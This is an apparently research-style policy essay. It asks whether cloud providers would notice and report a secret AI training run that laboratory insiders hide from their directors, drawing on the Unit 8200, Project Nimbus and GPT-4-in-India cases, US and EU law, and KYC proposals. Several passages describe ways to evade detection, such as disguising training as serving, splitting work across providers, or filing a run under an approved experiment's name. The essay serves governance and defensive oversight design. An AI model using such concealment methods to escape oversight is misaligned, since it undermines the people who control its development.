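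Many of the records that Covington searched must have existed in May. The second review probably reached a different result partly because its question was easier to answer from such records. Invoices and emails can show whether a particular military unit was storing a lot of data in the Netherlands and paying for AI services, but hardly whether a cloud service contributed to somebody's death. Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting and noted that some of the newspaper's sources, who were outside Microsoft, had information that the company could not access.

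A director who suspected a secret project would learn more by asking the provider about one large job on particular dates than by asking whether the laboratory was hiding anything.

### What came out in 2026

In spring 2026 a team from Microsoft's headquarters went to Israel to examine how the local sales department worked with the Defense Ministry. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the investigators summoned Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, over a claim that local management had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Haimovich and several managers responsible for governance then left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the Israeli office.

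Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) gives no such reason. It praises Haimovich's record and says he will follow a new path in technology and artificial intelligence. But Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* also attributes his departure directly to the findings of an internal review. Microsoft declined to comment on the Globes report.

In May, the digital rights group EFF and four other organisations called on Microsoft to release its findings. The company published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in June. It confirms that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September and that nobody had looked at the customer's content. The summary does not mention the departures in Israel, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out, or address whether employees there misled their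 superiors.

In the summary, Microsoft's planned improvements include closer oversight of employees' security clearances in some countries and clearer ways to pass concerns between teams. A clearance lets an employee learn a government's secrets, usually on condition that the employee does not repeat them to colleagues without one. The plans are a clue that clearances may have kept information from Microsoft's head office, although the company did not say so.

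If the press reports are right, knowledge of the project did not spread beyond the Israeli subsidiary. This supports the idea that staff who work alongside a customer learn the most about its plans. But they may also be the staff most sympathetic to the customer. An Amazon engineer who has spent two years helping Anthropic may have friends there, or hope for a job there, and so be less inclined to report something odd. National loyalty in wartime presumably discourages reporting more than friendship or the hope of a job does.

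Microsoft's decision may have come too late to affect the recordings. Sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the country after the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon. Insiders at a laboratory who heard that a provider was asking questions could similarly copy the latest weights to another supplier and carry on there, although they would probably need the same kind of chip.

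### Project Nimbus

Israel signed a $1.2 billion cloud contract, called Project Nimbus, with Google and Amazon in 2021. The project serves government ministries and the defence establishment. Microsoft also bid for the contract but lost.

Google knew before it signed its cloud contract with Israel that it could not fully monitor what Israel did with its tools, according to an internal report that The Intercept (2025) obtained. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer who reviewed parts of the report, interprets it as Google's acknowledgment that it would not be able to screen periodically for effects on human rights (Asser Institute, *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel*).

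Google would know so little partly because of how it staffed the project. The Intercept's article, as quoted in *Israel created a classified team inside Google*, describes a "Classified Team" of Israeli nationals with security clearances who work for Google. Part of the team's job is to receive information from Israel "that cannot be shared with" the company. The team also takes part in training and drills with Israel's security agencies.

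A member of this team might therefore know what an Israeli agency was building, while Google's executives had agreed in advance not to find out. Keeping secrets from head office was part of the team's job, whereas in the Unit 8200 case head office suspected its local staff of doing so. The documents describe what the team was designed to do, but they do not establish what its members have learned.

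The contract also limits what the providers can do with what they discover. +972, Local Call and The Guardian obtained documents from Israel's Finance Ministry, including a final version of the contract. According to +972's report, reprinted by Pearls and Irritations as *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’*, Google and Amazon agreed to disregard their own terms of service. EFF notes that they reportedly cannot refuse to serve particular government agencies, including the military. Microsoft had no such agreement with Israel, so it could enforce its ordinary terms against Unit 8200.

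The "wink" in the title is a way to warn Israel when a foreign court or government demands its data. According to The Jerusalem Post, the provider makes a payment to Israel's Finance Ministry, and a code in the payment identifies the country that demanded the data. Providers often tell customers about legal demands, but this system was reportedly meant to get around orders that forbid them to.

Google and Amazon both denied to The Guardian that they evade their legal obligations. EFF quotes Google's public position that the Nimbus contract is "not directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads". When The Intercept asked Google how much it could see of Israel's use, the company did not answer. It sent a statement from the year before, which said that it had been "very clear" about the contract and the terms that govern it. EFF reports that Amazon did not acknowledge its request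 for information.

Google's description of the contract is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) reports that both the Defense Ministry and the army are Nimbus customers. Globes reported in May 2026 that defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems from Microsoft to the two Nimbus providers. This work has moved from a company that could cut off the army under its standard terms to companies that have reportedly given up much of their power to do so.

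Nimbus shows that a customer can negotiate to keep a provider uninformed. Anthropic might be able to get similar terms from Google because its minimum commitment is about 100 times the value of the whole Nimbus contract, but it also badly needs Google's chips, which weakens its position. There is no public sign that any laboratory has asked a provider to disregard the provider's own terms. A request to wall off the account team would be more ordinary.

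### The test of GPT-4 in India

The third case is the only one involving an AI laboratory's own directors, and the provider took part in the events rather than observing them.

Before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI set up a joint deployment safety board with Microsoft to review powerful models before either company released them. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that Microsoft had not waited for the board's approval before quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in late 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4.

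Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. It also confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, but said that the board approved them later.

OpenAI's directors, who sat on a different board, had not heard about any of this. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that they learned of it by chance, when an OpenAI employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a meeting of about six hours and asked about the missing approval. Neither Sam Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned it during the meeting. Hagey describes the episode as one of several that damaged the independent directors' trust in Altman before they dismissed him in November 2023.

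Microsoft had all four levels of knowledge about the test, since its own staff ran it. They knew which model they were using, what it was for and who had decided to go ahead. They could also have known that the safety board had not reviewed the test, because Microsoft was represented on it. They may not have known that OpenAI's directors were unaware of the test. Microsoft dealt mainly with OpenAI's managers and could have assumed that the managers kept their own board informed. No published account suggests that anyone at Microsoft checked whether they had.

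The joint safety board had people from both companies examine the same model, but it could review only what somebody submitted, so it would never see a model that five people were hiding. In this case, a model that both companies knew about was tested on members of the public, apparently without the board's review.

### How close these cases come to a secret training run

| Case | Who at the provider knew most | Who did not know | How it came out | What followed |
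|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200 | Staff in Israel, reportedly including the purpose of the storage | Microsoft's head office, by its own account | Leaks to journalists | Microsoft disabled some services, and the data reportedly moved elsewhere |
| Project Nimbus | Possibly Google's Classified Team | Google's management, by its own forecast | Leaked company and government documents | The contract continues |
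| India test | Microsoft's staff who ran the test | OpenAI's directors | An OpenAI employee spoke to a director | The directors trusted Altman less |

As far as the public record shows, people raised the alarm in all of these cases, rather than any provider's machine records, and most of them did not work for the provider's head office. Machine and billing records became useful to Microsoft once journalists had made the allegation. But these cases are a biased sample, because newspapers would not have reported a case in which an engineer spotted something in the records and the company settled it quietly, or one in which everybody who knew kept silent.

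The two Israeli customers were governments, and their leaders wanted the work done. Sariel commanded Unit 8200, promoted the project to his superiors and received a large budget for it. These cases therefore show whether a provider can learn what a customer is doing, but not whether it would recognise that a few people inside the customer were deceiving the rest. In India the directors were uninformed, but the case concerned the release of a finished model, and anyone in the test could see Bing's answers. Only the people keeping a model secret would see its output.

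Far more people also knew about the surveillance system than would know about a secret training run. It had been running since 2022. Soldiers used it every day, engineers from two organisations maintained it, and some of these people thought it was contributing to civilian deaths, which gave them a strong reason to talk to a journalist. An engineer who helps restart a six-week training run has no comparable reason, because the job looks like all the others.

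Microsoft also had a rule against mass surveillance, which its lawyers could apply once they found evidence of the storage in the Netherlands. If they found a training run on 20,000 accelerators in OpenAI's account, they would see nothing wrong, because the terms allow OpenAI to train models.

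## Whether a provider would tell anyone

Suppose a laboratory tells its cloud provider's account team that 20,000 of its accelerators are serving users, and an engineer at the provider then helps restart a training job on them and notices the discrepancy. The engineer has no authority over the laboratory and has probably never met its directors. The directors would find out only if several people at the provider passed the information on, and most of them would have some reason not to.

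### From the engineer to the laboratory's board

The engineer would probably mention it to a colleague first. The colleague might suggest a harmless explanation, such as that the laboratory has moved its users to another site, and such an explanation would nearly always be right. If the engineer were still uneasy, they could go to a manager. But a support manager's job is to keep machines running, and a customer training models on hardware it has paid for has not caused a fault.

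The manager might pass the question to the account manager, who would naturally ask the customer. If the usual contact there is one of the insiders, they would learn that someone had noticed, and could improve their cover story or end the run early.

If the question went to the legal department instead, the lawyers would ask whether the customer had broken the terms of service and whether the provider had a duty to report anything. The answer to both is probably no. They would also consider the provider's promise to keep the customer's information confidential. Telling a journalist would almost certainly break that promise, but telling the laboratory's directors probably would not, because the provider made the promise to the company they govern. Still, a cautious lawyer might advise the provider to speak only to the contacts named in the contract.

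The provider's leaders could ignore that advice, but they normally deal with the laboratory's chief executive, who may be running the secret project. They would have to write to another director without telling the chief executive. At a US company with listed shares, such as Anthropic, the board's audit committee must have a procedure for receiving complaints about accounting, so the provider could at least send its letter there.

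In this account, the engineer has to raise the matter, a manager has to take it seriously, the lawyers have to allow it, an executive has to write the letter, and a director has to act on it. If each has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 3%.

A long run gives the provider's staff more than one opportunity to act. The illustrative run on 50,000 chips might need about 15 manual repairs. If each repair had an independent 3% chance of leading to action, the chance over the whole run would be about 37%. These probabilities are only for illustration, and the repairs would not be independent, because a manager who dismissed the first question would probably dismiss the fifth.

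A private conversation could avoid most of these steps. OpenAI's directors learned about the test in India because an employee spoke to one of them in a hallway. A provider's engineer might similarly ask a friend on the laboratory's infrastructure team what the job was. The friend could find out more easily, and could approach a director without going through anyone at the provider.

### What a provider could lose by speaking up

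Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 was $24.1 billion, about 7% of its reported total of $331.8 billion. In the following quarter it was $10 billion, about 11% of the total, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. That is more than Microsoft earned in the quarter from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences for PCs and its Surface devices. Microsoft's AI business depends on OpenAI much more heavily, for around 70% of its revenue, according to Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*.

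At $10 billion a quarter, Microsoft receives about $109 million a day from OpenAI. At the reserved price assumed earlier, the hidden six-week run would be worth about $27 million, which Microsoft receives from OpenAI every six hours. Losing the run would matter little to Microsoft, but an executive would think carefully before accusing OpenAI's managers of deceiving their board.

Providers also profit from the laboratories' rising value. Microsoft recorded $6.5 billion of net gains on its OpenAI investment in the year to June 2026, after $4.8 billion of net losses the year before. The gain came mainly from OpenAI's restructuring, so it is little help in predicting what Microsoft will earn from the stake. Microsoft also gained $3.2 billion on its Anthropic stake in the June quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*.

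Amazon has more to lose this way. A scandal that took 10% off the value of its $238.7 billion stake in Anthropic would cost Amazon about $24 billion on paper, more than twice the average yearly minimum that Anthropic has agreed to spend on Amazon's cloud.

However, a large shareholder may want the board to know. Executives who secretly use a quarter of the research chips are wasting the shareholders' money, and the directors could stop them without publicity. These financial interests therefore discourage a provider from going to the press or a regulator more than from writing privately to the board.

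The contracts give some protection to a provider that asks awkward questions. Anthropic cannot leave Amazon merely because the questions annoy it, but a leak of confidential information might count as a serious breach that Amazon could not remedy, which would let Anthropic cancel. SpaceX has less protection, because Anthropic will soon be able to leave on 90 days' notice.

Individual employees have their own interests. An account manager whose pay depends on sales would be reluctant to upset the largest customer. An engineer might worry about looking foolish or losing an interesting assignment. But neither owns much of the customer, and an engineer who believes that a model is dangerous may care more about the danger than about the provider's revenue.

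### Reasons for a provider to ask questions

Executives at a provider that competes with the lab might be curious about a run that technicians find unremarkable. If Microsoft still has its 2025 rights to models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, those rights also cover a hidden model. Microsoft would then have a commercial reason to ask what the run had produced, and might keep asking after a vague answer. But it would want the model for itself, and if the insiders handed it over, Microsoft would have no further commercial reason to tell the board.

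Reputation matters mostly after something has gone wrong. If a secret model caused serious harm, journalists and courts would want to know whose machines had trained it and who had noticed. The emails from Musk's lawsuit show that executives' private remarks about a customer can become public years later. A sensible lawyer would know that an unanswered written warning from an engineer would look very bad.

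The legal risk also depends on what the provider knows. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can act against anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial assistance to a securities fraud. If a listed laboratory's executives were lying to investors about the project, the Commission might act against a provider whose staff had worked this out but kept supplying the machines. A provider that had never asked would be much safer. The threat of liability may therefore persuade a provider to act on a warning it has already received, but discourage it from looking for more.

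### Using the secret, or joining the project

A provider that discovered a secret project could also exploit it. Its executives might demand the weights, a better price or a larger share of the laboratory's future spending. The insiders could not complain to their board without revealing what they had done. But a provider that made such a bargain would become part of the deception and find it harder to expose the project later.

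The insiders might approach the provider first, especially if they needed machines the laboratory had not reserved. They could offer early access to the model in return for capacity and silence. Altman's 2017 offer to share technology with Microsoft was part of an ordinary commercial negotiation, but it shows that a laboratory can offer technology when it does not want to pay full price.

A provider that joined the scheme would help it more than one that only kept quiet. It could classify the cluster as a sensitive internal project, assign a few trusted technicians and keep the records from other staff. Its finance and planning departments, and possibly its board, would then also have to believe a cover story. For Microsoft or Amazon, the risk looks out of proportion to the likely gain unless their leaders believed the model would give them an enormous advantage, which is also when the secret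 project would be most dangerous.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, no general rule in the United States or the EU appears to require a cloud provider to report an American laboratory's large training run. The proposals that came closest were mostly about foreign customers.

On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024). They would also have had to report transactions that could let a foreign customer train a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks. This duty would have depended on what the provider knew, but deliberately avoiding the facts would have counted as knowledge, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. Providers would therefore have gained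 less by not asking what their customers were doing.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have adopted it since. The rule was based partly on the revoked executive order of 2023 and partly on an order from January 2021. Even if Commerce revived it, the rule would not cover OpenAI or Anthropic, because they are American customers.

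In September 2024, Commerce proposed a second rule that would have required companies to report quarterly on planned training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters they owned. A provider would have had to report that a cluster existed, but not what each customer was doing with it. The authority for the rule came from the revoked order, and Commerce does not appear to have adopted this rule either.

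National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded in 2025 that no US export control would restrict renting out cloud computing once Commerce had withdrawn the AI Diffusion Rule. There is an exception for some military uses. Kharon reports that Commerce warned companies in May 2025 that they might need a licence to supply computing for a Chinese company's models if they had "knowledge" of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

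The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Latham & Watkins note that the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. Both versions are meant to keep foreign adversaries away from American chips, so a wider definition would not help the directors of an American laboratory.

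California came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to ask who a customer was and what it wanted the machines for, whenever the customer rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. Operators would also have had to keep records and be able to shut down the customer's models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

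| Law | Who has the main duties | What it could mean for a hidden run |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers of frontier models | A large developer has to report on catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, so hiding one could make its reports false |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Large developers of frontier models | A provider has no separate duty to report a customer's run |
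| EU AI Act (2024) | Companies that put models or AI systems on the EU market, and some users | A developer may have to notify the European Commission, but a model it never releases may be exempt |

The EU law uses "provider" to mean a company that develops a model, so readers can mistakenly think it gives cloud companies those duties. It places extra obligations on general-purpose models above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the hidden six-week run used an estimated 2.5 × 10²⁵. A model of that size could therefore be subject to the law if the laboratory released it in Europe, but the duty to notify would fall on the laboratory, whose managers are hiding the run.

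### Would the law protect the engineer?

If nobody has to report a secret project, whether it comes to light depends largely on whether an employee can report it safely. The main federal proposal to protect such employees is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which was still a bill in July 2026. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several gaps in it.

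The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as a person or company engaged in commerce that pays someone for work. The bill would therefore probably bar Amazon from dismissing one of its engineers for making a protected report about Anthropic. However, Anthropic does not pay the engineer, so the bill might not stop Anthropic from asking Amazon to remove the engineer from its account.

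Gitau and colleagues describe a similar gap for people who test a laboratory's models while working for an outside organisation. They would extend protection to anyone a company has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to companies that can influence the person's work through a contract. These changes might cover an Amazon engineer who works inside Anthropic, but they might not cover a technician who had seen only power readings.

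The bill also limits what the engineer can report. It covers breaches of federal law connected with AI, and substantial and specific dangers to the public to which a company has failed to respond appropriately. A reasonable belief is enough, but an engineer who cannot read the code may have little basis for one. They know only that a cluster is training a model when someone said it was serving users. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to remove the words about the company's response, so that a whistleblower reporting a danger would not also have to show that the company failed to respond appropriately.

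The engineer also has to tell the right person, because the bill protects only reports to a supervisor, to colleagues with the power to investigate, and to regulators, law enforcement or Congress. A director of the laboratory does not seem to be in any of these groups, because the laboratory is not the engineer's employer. The engineer might therefore have no protected way to tell the people who could most easily recognise the deception.

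Existing law may protect some whistleblowers at providers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report fraud against the shareholders of a listed company, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that it also covers employees of the company's contractors. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so an engineer at one of its suppliers may have this protection. But the engineer would have to suspect fraud against shareholders, and a run that the board has not heard of is not necessarily fraud.

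California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are a developer's employees who work on serious safety risks. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader and expressly covers people who work for a company's suppliers. It protects reports about breaches of certain EU laws, now including the AI Act, but an unreleased model may not breach any of them.

### Giving providers a formal role

Heim and colleagues propose to make reporting part of a provider's job rather than an act of courage by one employee. They describe four roles, which would have different effects on a secret project:

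| Role | What the provider does | Likely effect on a secret project |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protects weights, code and data from theft | Little, and it would protect the secret model too |
| Record keeping | Keeps organised records of who used how much computing | Investigators could reconstruct the run long after it ended |
| Verification | Checks who the customer is and whether its description of the work is true | The provider might discover that machines described as serving users were training a model |
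| Enforcement | Restricts or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules | The provider could stop the run once someone had established a violation |

Other industries already have such duties. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to let some people board, and some countries require telephone and internet companies to retain customer data. Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as a separate question. A provider might keep most records to itself until it received a warrant or found a violation, while a regulator might want to hear about very large training runs immediately.

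They also want the rules to cover companies that supply their own computing. Otherwise, Google could avoid the rules for its own models by describing DeepMind's work as internal use.

An earlier paper by two of the same researchers looks more closely at what a provider should ask. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrow the idea from banking, where institutions have to identify customers and report suspicious activity. Their scheme would apply above a threshold of computing, initially around the amount used for GPT-4. Its possible requirements include:

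- The provider collects the names of the customer's senior managers and board members.
- The customer explains in general terms what it wants the computing for.
- The provider watches for use that does not fit the explanation, such as training where it expected a model to be serving users.
- The provider reports high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs could include unclear funding or a request for far more computing than leading models normally need.

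Egan and Heim want the list of directors mainly so that a provider can find out who is behind a company, including any ties to hostile states. But the provider could also use the list to find someone to contact if it suspected that the managers were hiding something. Comparing the stated purpose with the actual use would help more directly, although a leading laboratory could state only that it trains and runs AI models. To catch the insiders, the provider would need a separate statement of purpose for each large block of machines.

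The history of banking suggests that a legal duty to report is not enough. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people split larger sums across several days or accounts. Insiders could likewise split a project across several cloud companies, though this is difficult for ordinary training.

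Providers could catch some of this by sharing information, but Egan and Heim warn that US competition law may restrict what rivals can share. They ask the government for guidance. Caution is justified, because a shared database of laboratories' training runs would give Amazon, Google and Microsoft a great deal of information about each other's customers and about companies that compete with all three.

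American law also gives banks two protections that cloud providers would need. It shields banks from lawsuits over their reports and forbids them from telling the customer that they have filed one. Without the second rule, a provider might send a routine notice to the manager who was hiding the run.

### A list for the directors

Any scheme that relies on suspicion will produce false alarms. Suppose providers examine 1,000 large training runs in a year, one of which is secret. Their method has a 90% chance of flagging the secret run, but it also flags 5% of the others. The providers would raise about 50 false alarms, so even if they caught the secret run, only about one alarm in 51 would be correct. Directors would soon stop taking the alarms seriously, and laboratories could fairly complain about the intrusion.

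A provider could avoid most of this by reporting jobs without judging them. A laboratory's contract could require each large provider to send a list of the laboratory's ten largest jobs to a committee of independent directors every quarter, so that no director would have to think of asking for it. If the directors didn't recognize a job, they would ask about it rather than accuse anyone, and nobody at the provider would have to decide whether the laboratory's managers were honest.

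This would also answer much of the concern about privacy. The list contains no code, data or weights, and it goes to the customer. Sending the same list to a government would be more intrusive. Heim and colleagues accept that officials could misuse such information, but point out that their proposal concerns a few companies with very large workloads rather than ordinary people's use of the cloud.

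The list would still be valuable to a rival. Amazon's operations staff could already compile one, but a regular report would make it easier for Amazon's own model developers to get it. The companies could have an outside auditor collect the lists and report only to the laboratory's directors. An auditor with lists from every supplier could also add them together, which no single provider can do, without the providers having to exchange anything.

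Letting providers cut off a laboratory on their own judgement would be unwise. A few companies own most of the world's AI computing, and several of them sell models that compete with their customers'. They could easily abuse a power to stop a rival's training run because it looked suspicious. Strict rules could also strengthen these companies, because a small cloud company would find it harder to pay for the checks. Microsoft, which can afford the compliance staff, publicly supported customer identification in 2023. If providers only keep records and report them, the decision to stop a run can stay with the laboratory's board, a regulator or a court.

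*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group might use AI to seize power and makes a related proposal. It recommends that laboratories share information about how they use their computing, and that their security be strong enough to withstand even their own senior executives. Its main recommendations are for AI developers and governments, and it gives cloud providers no specific role. But a laboratory's report on its own computing comes from people who work for its executives, and a supplier's list would be a way to check it.

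The directors would need to put such a clause in the contracts before anyone had a project to hide. Executives might object that the list was unnecessary or, with some truth, that it was a security risk. The insiders could still enter the secret run under the name of an approved experiment. A director would then see 20,000 accelerators listed under a familiar title, and would have to ask someone outside the project to show what the experiment had produced.
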